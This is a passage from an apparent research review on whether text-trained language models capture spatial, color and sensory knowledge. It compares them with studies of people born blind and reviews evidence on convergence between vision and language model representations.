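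Puzzles that require inference give much weaker results. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, had models combine several relations, follow changes of viewpoint, or track an object through a list of moves. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. With English prompts, probes of Qwen 2.5 7B reached an R² of 0.37 for relative position and 0.40 for the position after a series of moves. The probes recovered almost no information about orientation. The scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply toward the last ones.

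Probes of Llama 3 8B did about as well, at 0.38 and 0.39. Yet Llama answered only 4 and 2 percent of these puzzles correctly, compared with 49 and 62 percent for Qwen. Llama's scores are so low for multiple-choice questions that it probably often failed to answer in the required form. Either way, two models with similarly decodable positions can differ greatly in how they use them. An and colleagues found that editing the activations could change answers, but they describe the spatial information as fragmented across tasks and only weakly integrated into the final prediction.

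### Drawing without having seen a picture

A model that fails to draw a house may not know how to arrange the parts, or may be bad at writing drawing code. To separate these explanations, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, gave two tasks to eight models trained on text and code. In both, the model had to write a short program that draws on a 24-by-24 grid with six simple commands, such as those for a circle and a line.

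In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and color of each shape but not what the shapes depicted. For each shape, the score was the area shared by the requested and drawn versions divided by the total area they covered, and these scores were averaged. In the layout task, the prompt named an object or scene and the model had to choose the arrangement. Two models that can process images rated these drawings from 0 to 5.

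| Model | Translation (0 to 1) | Layout, first judge | Layout, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | 4.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | 3.83 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | 2.87 |

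All the models can turn a stated arrangement into code, so something else must explain the large differences in layout. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, although the second gave higher scores. When two human raters agreed on which of two drawings was better, the judges chose the same drawing 82 and 77 percent of the time.

Layout scores still depend on more than spatial skill, because a model must also know what a flag or a bicycle looks like and make an attempt to draw it. Depending on the kind of prompt, 12 to 27 percent of CodeLlama's working programs just filled the canvas with nearly one color. The average score also rose by 0.37 points when the models wrote SVG, a common text format for web graphics, even after the researchers reduced the drawings to the same coarse grid. Nedungadi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen a lot of SVG in training, in which case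 some of the better drawings may be partly remembered.

They also looked for a plan of the drawing in the model's activations before it wrote any code. They divided the canvas into 36 blocks and trained a linear probe to predict how often the model's repeated drawings would cover each block. For all eight models, the probe was more accurate than a prediction from the words of the prompt, by an average of 0.16 in R².

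For GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the researchers split this target into the average of the other seven models' drawings for the same prompt and the model's own departure from that average. The probe predicted the average with an R² of 0.55 for GLM and 0.57 for Gemma. For the departure, R² was about zero, even though each model's drawings were consistent enough to allow a score of about 0.9. The activations contain the usual layout for such a picture, but the probe found no sign of the particular drawing the model will make. With only 145 prompts and a linear probe, the test could have missed a more complicated plan.

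The coordinates of the shapes already in the code affect whether the models continue drawing. The researchers stopped a program after its first shape and added the second shape either where the model had put it or in a part of the canvas that the model had left empty. GLM continued drawing 44 percent of the time when the second shape was in its original place and 85 percent of the time when it was displaced. For Gemma, the figures were 3 and 41 percent. A smaller displacement had a weaker effect. Because the researchers edited the code and not the activations, we can't tell whether the models rely on the layout that the probe found.

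### What would show that a model uses a map?

If a model uses an internal map, an edit that moves Lyon to the latitude of Oslo should also lead the model to give Lyon colder winters, longer summer days, different neighbors and a greater distance from Rome. In a model that uses separate labels, the edit might change only one of these answers. Heinzerling and Inui came closest to this test by asking about other properties after each edit, but they were looking for unwanted side effects, not consistent geography.

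Without such a test, the edits show that models use some information about place, most clearly which state a city is in, but not that they use distances. In Patel and Pavlick's compass experiment, GPT-3 applied relations learned from text to pairings it could not have memorized, which is evidence of use that decoding cannot provide. For color, the only evidence of use in these studies is the names that models give. None of the studies moved a color along the hue circle inside a model to see whether "orange" would change to "yellow".

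## What can language alone teach people and models about the senses?

People born blind, like text-only models, learn color words without seeing the colors. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are "yellow" might take the word to mean a kind of texture. Experiments since the 1970s show that people born blind know far more than this, and that people, like models, can have information about color without using it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) cite a study in which blind people gave less weight to color than sighted people did when judging the similarity of everyday objects, even if they knew that bananas are yellow.

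### Do people born blind know which colors are alike?

Shepard and Cooper (1992) compared blind, colorblind and sighted people and found that blind people can tell warm colors from cool ones. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018) had people rate the similarity of pairs of colors and turned the ratings into a map. For some blind participants the map resembled the color wheel, as it had in a 1978 experiment by Marmor. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), who review these results in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, stress that blind people vary a good deal.

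In a 2021 experiment by Saysani's group, 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rated nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The blind participants agreed with one another less than the sighted participants did. The intraclass correlation was 0.35 for the blind group and 0.49 for the sighted group, where 1 would mean that everyone in a group gave the same ratings. But on average, both groups rated red as hot and blue as cold.

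Van Paridon and colleagues tested whether word statistics could predict these ratings. They trained fastText on American fiction and placed each color on a scale such as cold to hot by measuring how closely its vector pointed in the direction from "cold" to "hot". When a color was one standard deviation farther toward "hot" on this measure, sighted people's ratings were 0.68 standard deviations higher and blind people's were 0.46 higher. *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, a later analysis by van Paridon and Lupyan with 130 more sighted raters, reports 0.40 and 0.33 instead.

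Word statistics predicted sighted people's answers about color better than blind people's, even though blind people have no direct experience of color. This may be partly because blind participants agreed less with one another, which leaves less shared variation to predict. In *Embodied language of emotions*, a study of how people associate emotions with parts of the body, Italian word vectors did predict blind people's answers better, with a correlation of 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people.

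Because word vectors learn these associations mainly from indirect co-occurrence, some of the most useful sentences don't mention a color. Van Paridon and Lupyan measured how much each training sentence moved "blue" toward its final place between "hot" and "cold". One of the most effective sentences described cold seaside air without using the word "blue". When they removed all sentences with words that people had named as links, such as "ice" for cold and blue, the vectors predicted the ratings much less well. But this also removed 31 percent of the training text. Removing a random 31 percent would show how much of the loss came from having less text.

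### What do blind people think animals look like?

Kim and colleagues gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles once each by shape, skin texture and color. For each group, the researchers made a table of how often each pair of animals ended up in the same pile, then correlated the tables as in RSA. They also measured how consistently sighted people labeled their piles, using an index that is higher when people use fewer words and agree on them.

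| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Individual blind people with sighted group | Individual sighted people with rest of sighted group | Consistency of sighted people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Color was the easiest property to put into words, but blind and sighted people agreed on it least. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people learn about an animal's appearance mainly by inferring it from the kind of animal, rather than by remembering descriptions. A person who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers, but not that their breasts are red.

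The blind participants' mistakes support this. Thirty percent of them thought elephants have fur, 45 percent thought rhinos do, and 50 percent thought hippos do. Fur is a sensible guess for a land mammal. In another task, participants chose which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two. Sixty-five percent of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63 percent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

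But people may rarely mention a color even when it is easy to name, as Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the color mentioned most often was not the typical one. Elephants, for example, were more often "white" than "gray". Only a quarter of all color mentions gave the animal's typical color.

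A blind person who learned only from descriptions would therefore also do badly on animal colors. This removes the main argument against the idea that blind people learn from descriptions, although it does not explain why the participants attributed fur to elephants. Ostarek and colleagues add that people must learn what kind of animal a robin is before they can infer anything from that, and that they probably learn this from language too.

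### Word associations or reasoning about kinds?

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) argue in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that word statistics could supply much of what blind people know about how animals look. They measured how close the word vectors for animals were to the vectors for words such as "scales" and "feathers", and used these measurements to calculate how similar the animals were to each other. These similarities correlated with how blind and sighted people sorted the animals, more strongly for shape than for color. The vectors also contained information about which animals belong to the same biological group.

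They found the same for verbs of light. Bedny et al. (2019) had shown that people born blind distinguish a steady glow from a flash, and a brief peek from a long stare. Blind and sighted people's judgments of these verbs correlated at 0.90. Word vectors correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's, so they reproduced a good part of the pattern but left out much of what the two groups share.

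In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim and colleagues accept that language is a key source but note that, on every property, people agree with each other more than with the vectors. The vectors also led to errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Some test words, such as "fins" and "wings", came from sighted people's descriptions of shape and nearly identify the animal's biological group. A match on shape could therefore mostly reflect knowledge of these groups.

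The two explanations are closer than they first appear, because word vectors can generalize from one member of a kind to another. Suppose a corpus never mentions an ostrich's feathers, but "ostrich" and "heron" both appear near "nest", "egg" and "beak", and "heron" also appears near "feathers". A model that compresses these patterns will tend to place "ostrich" near "feathers" too. In effect, it has inferred that ostriches have feathers because they are birds, although nobody gave it a rule about birds. The same process can produce errors. Goldfish may have been linked to feathers because they appear alongside parrots and canaries in text about pets.

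Word vectors of this sort lack any obvious way to represent why a kind of thing has a property. To separate association from reasoning, researchers therefore need questions whose answers depend on those reasons.

### Objects that have their colors for a purpose

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and others asked 20 people born blind and a similar number of sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same color. Both groups thought two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. The color of a stop sign helps drivers recognize it, while a car works equally well in any color. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), the blind participants also understood why two bananas are likely to share a color. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the blind participants could make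 similar inferences about completely new objects from their category alone.

Blind people can have this understanding without knowing the color itself. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results in which only half of the blind participants named yellow as the color of bananas, or white as the color of polar bears, while all of the sighted participants did.

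Hauptman and colleagues extended the test to how many colors an object has. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people about 60 manufactured objects. Half were objects for which having many colors serves a purpose, such as a fairy tale book, which is meant to attract children. Each was paired with an object of similar shape that doesn't need many colors, such as an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both blind and sighted people gave higher estimates for the objects that benefit from many colors. When explaining their answers, sighted people often cited books they owned, while blind people cited what the colors were for.

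GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of either group, and it also gave more colors to the objects that benefit from them. Hauptman and colleagues treat it as a text-only model. The version they used took only text as input, but GPT-4 had learned from images in training. They leave open whether it reasons about purposes or draws on a huge store of remembered text. Its explanations can't settle this. For example, its explanation for the manual included the phrase "Most I've seen", which sounds like a person recalling manuals.

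The human results do not fully rule out association either. A person who has often heard children's books called "colorful" could give a high estimate without thinking about the publisher's aims. To reduce the influence of familiar phrases, Hauptman and colleagues could use invented objects and change only their purpose, for example by describing the same device once as a toy and once as surgical equipment.

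The differences between GPT-4's estimates for the two objects in each pair had a correlation of 0.60 with blind people's differences but only 0.23 with sighted people's, which could mean that GPT-4 and blind people rely on similar information. With only 30 pairs, however, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.55, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

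### Blind people have more than words

People born blind can touch, hear, smell and move, so their knowledge doesn't measure what language alone can teach. Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, but not its color, because touch gives experience of shape. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why their blind participants did better on shape than on color. For example, a blind person who has never touched a giraffe can understand that its neck is long because they know from touch what "long" means.

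When blind people learn from language that red is hot, they connect a color they cannot see with heat, which they can feel. A text-only model that learns the same association connects two words without having experienced either color or heat. Similar color ratings from blind people and word vectors therefore show that the association is present in language, but not that it has the same meaning in both cases.

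Experience of handling objects seems to matter too. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but not for objects that people do handle. A text-only model has no such experience, so we might expect it to do especially badly on questions about movement.

### How well do models rate smells and movements?

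Models make up for some of this by training on far more text than any person could read. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, they had models rate 4,442 English words to test what models learn from that much text.

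Xu and colleagues compared the models with people on two existing sets of ratings. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on features that don't refer to a particular sense. Xu and colleagues used seven of these features, including pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. For "flower", for example, people rated how much they experience it by smelling, not what it smells like.

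OpenAI's models at first answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly people experience each word. They then compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which the model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than people's agreement with each other.

| Model | Training data | Features without a particular sense (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
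|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models did not reach the human level on any sense or movement, even though a shortfall was harder to detect there than on the other features. Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each movement, compared with 22,730 for each of the other features.

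The paper describes a steady decline in how well models match people, from non-sensory features to the senses to movement. But in its representational similarity analysis, both model families did worse on movement, and only Google's did much worse on the senses. For the two OpenAI models combined, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensory features, but 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, and the senses and movement did not differ significantly.

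Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often than sensations, or that understanding movements may depend more on having a body. But the score for movement may also understate what models know. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things with the hand and arm correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, while its ratings on a related measure, grasping, correlated at 0.88. GPT-4 therefore seems to know a lot about which things people handle, even though it matches human ratings less well on the broader question about hands and arms.

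### Did images close the gap?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features related to vision. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 features was related to the visual ratings in the human data. The strength of that relationship explained 70 percent of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. A general improvement in GPT-4 would not obviously explain why its gains followed vision so closely.

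However, GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Agreement rose less on vision, from 1.44 below to 0.47 above. People's ratings of taste have almost no correlation with their ratings of vision (0.01), so training on images does not obviously explain the improvement on taste. The analysis of visual training used ratings averaged over people and model runs, which may be why its results differ.

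Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performs about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that language models are weak on the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, so if it matches GPT-4 on the visual features as well as overall, better training on text can produce much of the effect they attribute to images.

The four models in the main study are also several generations old. Their low scores show what those models had learned by 2023, but don't establish a limit on what anyone could learn from text. Asking newer text-only models the same questions would test that limit better.

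### Matching colors to ideas

Models are much better at judging which colors go with a word. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly 71 colors go with various concrete and abstract concepts. The ratings correlated strongly with people's and were more accurate than earlier estimates made from images. The researchers also used the ratings to choose colors for charts. People could work out what the colors meant, sometimes more easily than with colors chosen from human ratings.

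This is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 also did well on vision. It does not show what text alone can teach, because GPT-4 had learned from images. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the associations to patterns across language and perception in web data. But training on images and larger model size do not always help. In *Learning about color from language*, small word vectors trained on fiction predicted associations between colors and adjectives better than GPT-4 did.

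*Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), by Douglas Guilbeault, Ethan Nadler and others, avoids the problem of image training by using GPT-3.5. The researchers asked people and the model which of 12 colors best fit various words, including names of things with familiar colors, such as "blood", as well as numbers, academic subjects and invented words. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, more than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 colorblind men took part. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question more than 100 times.

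Within each human group, about 20 to 40 percent of people chose the same color for a given word, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. People most often chose blue for "math", and GPT-3.5 chose it even more consistently. For the invented word "gricker", people most often chose gray, while GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green. The model matched people less well when asked for the color least like a word. For "math", people most often chose pink, while GPT-3.5 chose purple.

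GPT-3.5's consistency differs somewhat from agreement among people, because a hundred answers from one model are more like a hundred answers from one person. A strong preference for green may therefore be specific to that model. Comparing many separately trained text-only models would show whether the preference comes from language.

The colorblind men's answers were closer to those of men with normal color vision than to GPT-3.5's. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colorblind people relied only on word statistics, their answers should be closer to the model's. He concludes that bodily experience also shapes how they think about color. In another part of the study, painters were the most likely to explain their choices in terms of bodily experience.

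The comparison with colorblind men is weak evidence for this conclusion. Most colorblind people see many colors, as Guilbeault partly acknowledges, and they share a culture with everyone else. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) found in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* that 64 colorblind men and 66 other men linked colors to similar emotions. The correlation between the groups was 0.82 for color words and 0.80 for colored patches. Colorblind men could have learned these associations from language, the colors they can see, or both.

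People born blind would be a more informative comparison, because they have bodies and emotions but have never seen a color. If they also tended to choose gray for "gricker", their agreement with sighted people could not come from seeing colors. It might come from the sound of the word, which they can hear but a text-only model cannot.

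## Do vision models and text models arrive at the same structure?

Text and CIELAB both come from people with color vision, so they may agree for that reason alone. A model trained only on photographs, without captions or labels, allows a more independent test, because a camera records a lemon's color whether or not anyone has written about it. If such a model and a text model arrange things similarly, the structure in the text is also present in what cameras record, not only in human judgment.

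*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, is the best-known prediction of such a match. It proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and larger models represent the objects behind them more accurately.

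Their mathematical argument concerns an idealized world of separate events, each with exactly one image and exactly one word. The PMI between two events therefore equals the PMI between their images and between their words. Huh and his co-authors show that certain models trained to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs learn vectors whose inner products equal PMI plus a constant. An image model and a text model of this kind therefore learn the same similarities between events.

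Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and any description of a total solar eclipse leaves something out. The researchers accept that two models can match only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis for networks that learn by predicting one view of something from another. Their theorem assumes that no information is lost and that the image and text models agree on which states of the world count as related. They also showed that a network trained on damaged copies of a single image or sentence uses part of its vectors for details specific to images or to text, and no rotation can align those parts. Next-word prediction is a form of this training,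 so the theory gives a reason to expect today's language models to match vision models only partially. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one of the proofs.

### Counting shared neighbors

To compare real models, researchers need items that exist in both forms, such as photographs with captions. They give the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each item, they find the *k* nearest photographs and the *k* nearest captions, and count how many items appear in both lists. The score is the average share of neighbors in common. In this invented example, *k* is 2:

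| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, apple | 1 of 2 |
| Orange | lemon, apple | lemon, apple | 2 of 2 |
| Apple | orange, tennis ball | orange, lemon | 1 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, orange | 1 of 2 |
| Racket | tennis ball, lemon | tennis ball, orange | 1 of 2 |

The score is 6 out of 10, or 0.6. This is barely better than chance, because picking two neighbors at random from the other four items would give 0.5 on average. With 1,024 items and ten neighbors, chance is only about 0.01.

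*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the average share of ten nearest neighbors they had in common. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models better, which is the main evidence for convergence. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

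Some of the vision models had also learned from language. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, matched the language models more closely than the other vision models did. Comparisons with models such as Meta's DINOv2 are more informative because those models learned from images alone.

### Colors in neighboring pixels

The same researchers tested their idea on color. They drew 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most 4 pixels apart, from the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They sorted the pixel colors into the cells of an RGB grid and treated each cell as a bare label, so the calculation had no information about which cells were similar. They then computed the PMI of each pair of labels, as one would for words.

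The researchers defined the dissimilarity of two colors as the highest PMI in the table minus the PMI of that pair. If the highest PMI were 5, a pair with a PMI of 4 would have a dissimilarity of 1, and a pair with a PMI of −1 would have a dissimilarity of 6. They then laid out the colors in three dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible.

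For text, they took 20 color words from the naming data that Abdou and colleagues used. They put each word into three sentences, such as "This color is red", and recorded vectors from RoBERTa and from SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa trained to distinguish sentences. The distances between these vectors gave two more layouts. They then rotated, shifted, resized and, if necessary, mirrored each layout to fit CIELAB as closely as possible.

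The plots look broadly alike, and the researchers conclude that co-occurrence in images and in text recovers roughly the same perceptual arrangement. But they give no score or baseline for the match, and they fitted each layout to CIELAB separately rather than comparing the pixel layout directly with the word layouts. A loose match can also look good in a plot, as the low RSA scores for color words show.

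The pixel layout may arise simply because nearby pixels often lie on the same surface, where the light changes gradually, so a red pixel tends to have a slightly darker or lighter red beside it. Counting such pairs shows which RGB values are similar, and colors that are close in RGB are generally close in CIELAB too. Fitting the layout to both RGB and CIELAB would show whether the photographs contain anything more specific to human vision. Writers rarely use color words together to list the shades of one surface, so the two layouts could agree for different reasons.

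The photographs also depend partly on people, although they are not written descriptions. Engineers gave cameras three kinds of color sensor to suit human eyes. A camera built for bees, which see ultraviolet light, would record different colors. People also chose the photographs, which show ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They painted the trucks in them, but did not decide which colors appear next to each other on a frog.

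### Matching images and text without pairs

The neighbor score relies on knowing which caption goes with which photograph. A harder test is to match images and text without knowing the pairs, as in the unsupervised alignment of colors. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged a vision model's vectors for each of ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, and did the same with a text model's vectors for the class names. An algorithm then paired the image averages with the text averages by comparing the distances within each set. With DINOv2 as the vision model, it matched 80 percent of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100 percent on a similar collection, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

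Averaging the images by class requires labels. When the researchers let an algorithm group the images instead, the best combination of models classified 51.1 percent of them correctly. Accuracy also fell as they added classes, even though they had used the true pairing to choose sets of classes that fit well. They also note that shuffling the true pairing lowered the neighbor score even for networks with random, untrained weights, so some of the agreement must come from the images and texts themselves.

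Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, including Isola, moved from class averages to individual images and captions in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026). The images and captions came from separate sets, so no image had its own caption in the data. Their method groups each set into 30 clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities, and uses the result as a first guess. It then alternates between pairing items and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs.

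The researchers tested the rotation on new images by measuring the share of captions that landed closer to an image than its true caption did. A perfect match scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. The average across 21 pairs of models was 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. The researchers therefore claim only a coarse alignment.

In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the error by combining models before the search. They merged seven sets of vectors from vision models into one space and three sets from language models into another, then looked for a single rotation between the two spaces. They counted a run as a failure if its error was above 0.05. For comparison, the table includes a rotation fitted to true pairs.

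| Method | Average error | Failed runs | Captions ranked above the true one, out of 40,504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vision and one text model, no pairs | 0.1457 | 68 of 105 | about 5,900 |
| Combined models, no pairs | 0.0099 | 0 of 105 | about 400 |
| Rotation fitted to 41,391 true pairs | 0.0036 | 0 of 105 | about 150 |

The alignment places thousands of unseen images near their captions, which an accidental resemblance between two similarity tables would not do. This is the strongest evidence that vision and text models share structure. But on average 400 wrong captions still rank above the right one, so the alignment finds the right kind of scene more reliably than the exact picture.

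The result also depends on the subject. These images show everyday scenes, which people both photograph and write about. On X-rays and other radiology images, and on molecules, the error was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Rotations fitted to true pairs had errors of only 0.15 on the radiology images and 0.056 on the molecules, so the models did share some structure. The search could not find it because its measure of fit scored incorrect matches above correct ones.

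### Larger samples and a corrected baseline

Critics mainly object to the original scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores even when their vectors are unrelated. CKA between unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of dimensions, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. Larger models also have more layers, so picking the best pair of layers gives them more chances of a high score.

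To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions at least 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including choosing the best layers. They then rescaled the scores so that the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceeded became zero. If that score were 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 would become (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart those items are. They present this as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it.

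*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions what counts as a neighbor when the collection is small. Ten images are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024, and some of the ten nearest count as neighbors only because the collection contains nothing closer. Among millions of items, a car photo's nearest neighbor in a vision model might show a car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbor in a language model might describe the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

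*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbors cover a smaller region as the collection grows. That is correct, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so close agreement is possible at that scale. Pairs of one image model and one text model don't reach it. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten, the match between images and text held steady. They accept that the two kinds of model share broad categories.

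Short captions might leave out finer details, so the researchers tested captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini. The match between text and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, it reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models, but measured by RSA, it reached only 51 to 58 percent. CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which items vary most, so the gap suggests that the models agree on the main divisions and differ on the rest.

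The researchers place much of the disagreement between text and vision models within categories. But when they computed RSA separately within each class of images, the match between text and vision models was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models, a larger share than for all the images together. The long captions may have helped, since a model trained on images chose which details to mention.

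### Do better language models still match vision better?

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original Wikipedia images. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not follow the earlier trend. The old trend line predicted their match with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average match would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58).

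The captions explain part of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models on several collections. A model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with its match to a vision model at 0.46 for the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with the match.

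With clean captions, the best separately trained models shared over 30 percent of their neighbors, compared with about 50 percent for two models of the same kind. They scored higher than CLIP on this measure, although CLIP is far better at finding an image's caption. CLIP is trained to place each image near its own caption, which doesn't require the images to have the same neighbors as the captions. The neighbor score therefore measures something different from the ability to translate between images and text. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items, so their result restores the trend for broad similarity but leaves open the objection about larger collections.

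### Is color part of what they share?

These large comparisons use whole scenes. An image model can place a photograph of a red bus near other buses, and a text model can do the same with its caption, without either placing red near orange. The layers that match best also suggest that the shared structure has little to do with color. On the Wikipedia images, Herbst and colleagues found the best match between layer 21 of a vision model and layer 30 of a language model, late in both networks. But the color geometry that Loyola and colleagues found in language models was strongest earlier. It was partly shared across languages and only weakly perceptual, and it matched CIELAB best in the early to intermediate layers and much less well toward the output. Most of the image models that Igali and Shamoi tested had also lost the human arrangement of colors by their final layer. Image and text models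 seem to agree most in layers where the match with human color space has already weakened. That leaves the pixel experiment, which has no score, as the only direct comparison of color in these studies.

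## Do language and perception carry the same latent, or does text merely describe perception?

Vision models and text models agree on broad kinds of scene, but we can't infer the cause from the agreement alone. Perception and text might both depend on an underlying variable such as hue or location, or writers might simply have reported what they saw. To compare these explanations, we need to define what it means for two sources to carry the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a definition in *Natural Latents*, where they examine when two minds that make the same predictions must also have concepts that translate into each other.

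### Two conditions for a shared variable

Call the two sources X₁ and X₂. Here, X₁ is what a person perceives and X₂ is what a person writes. A latent Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither source helps us predict the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either source alone is enough to work out Λ.

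Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Two separate chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one chunk by observing those in the other.

Real sources rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the violations in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the information that one source still gives about the other after we know Λ. The redundancy error, written H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see only one source.

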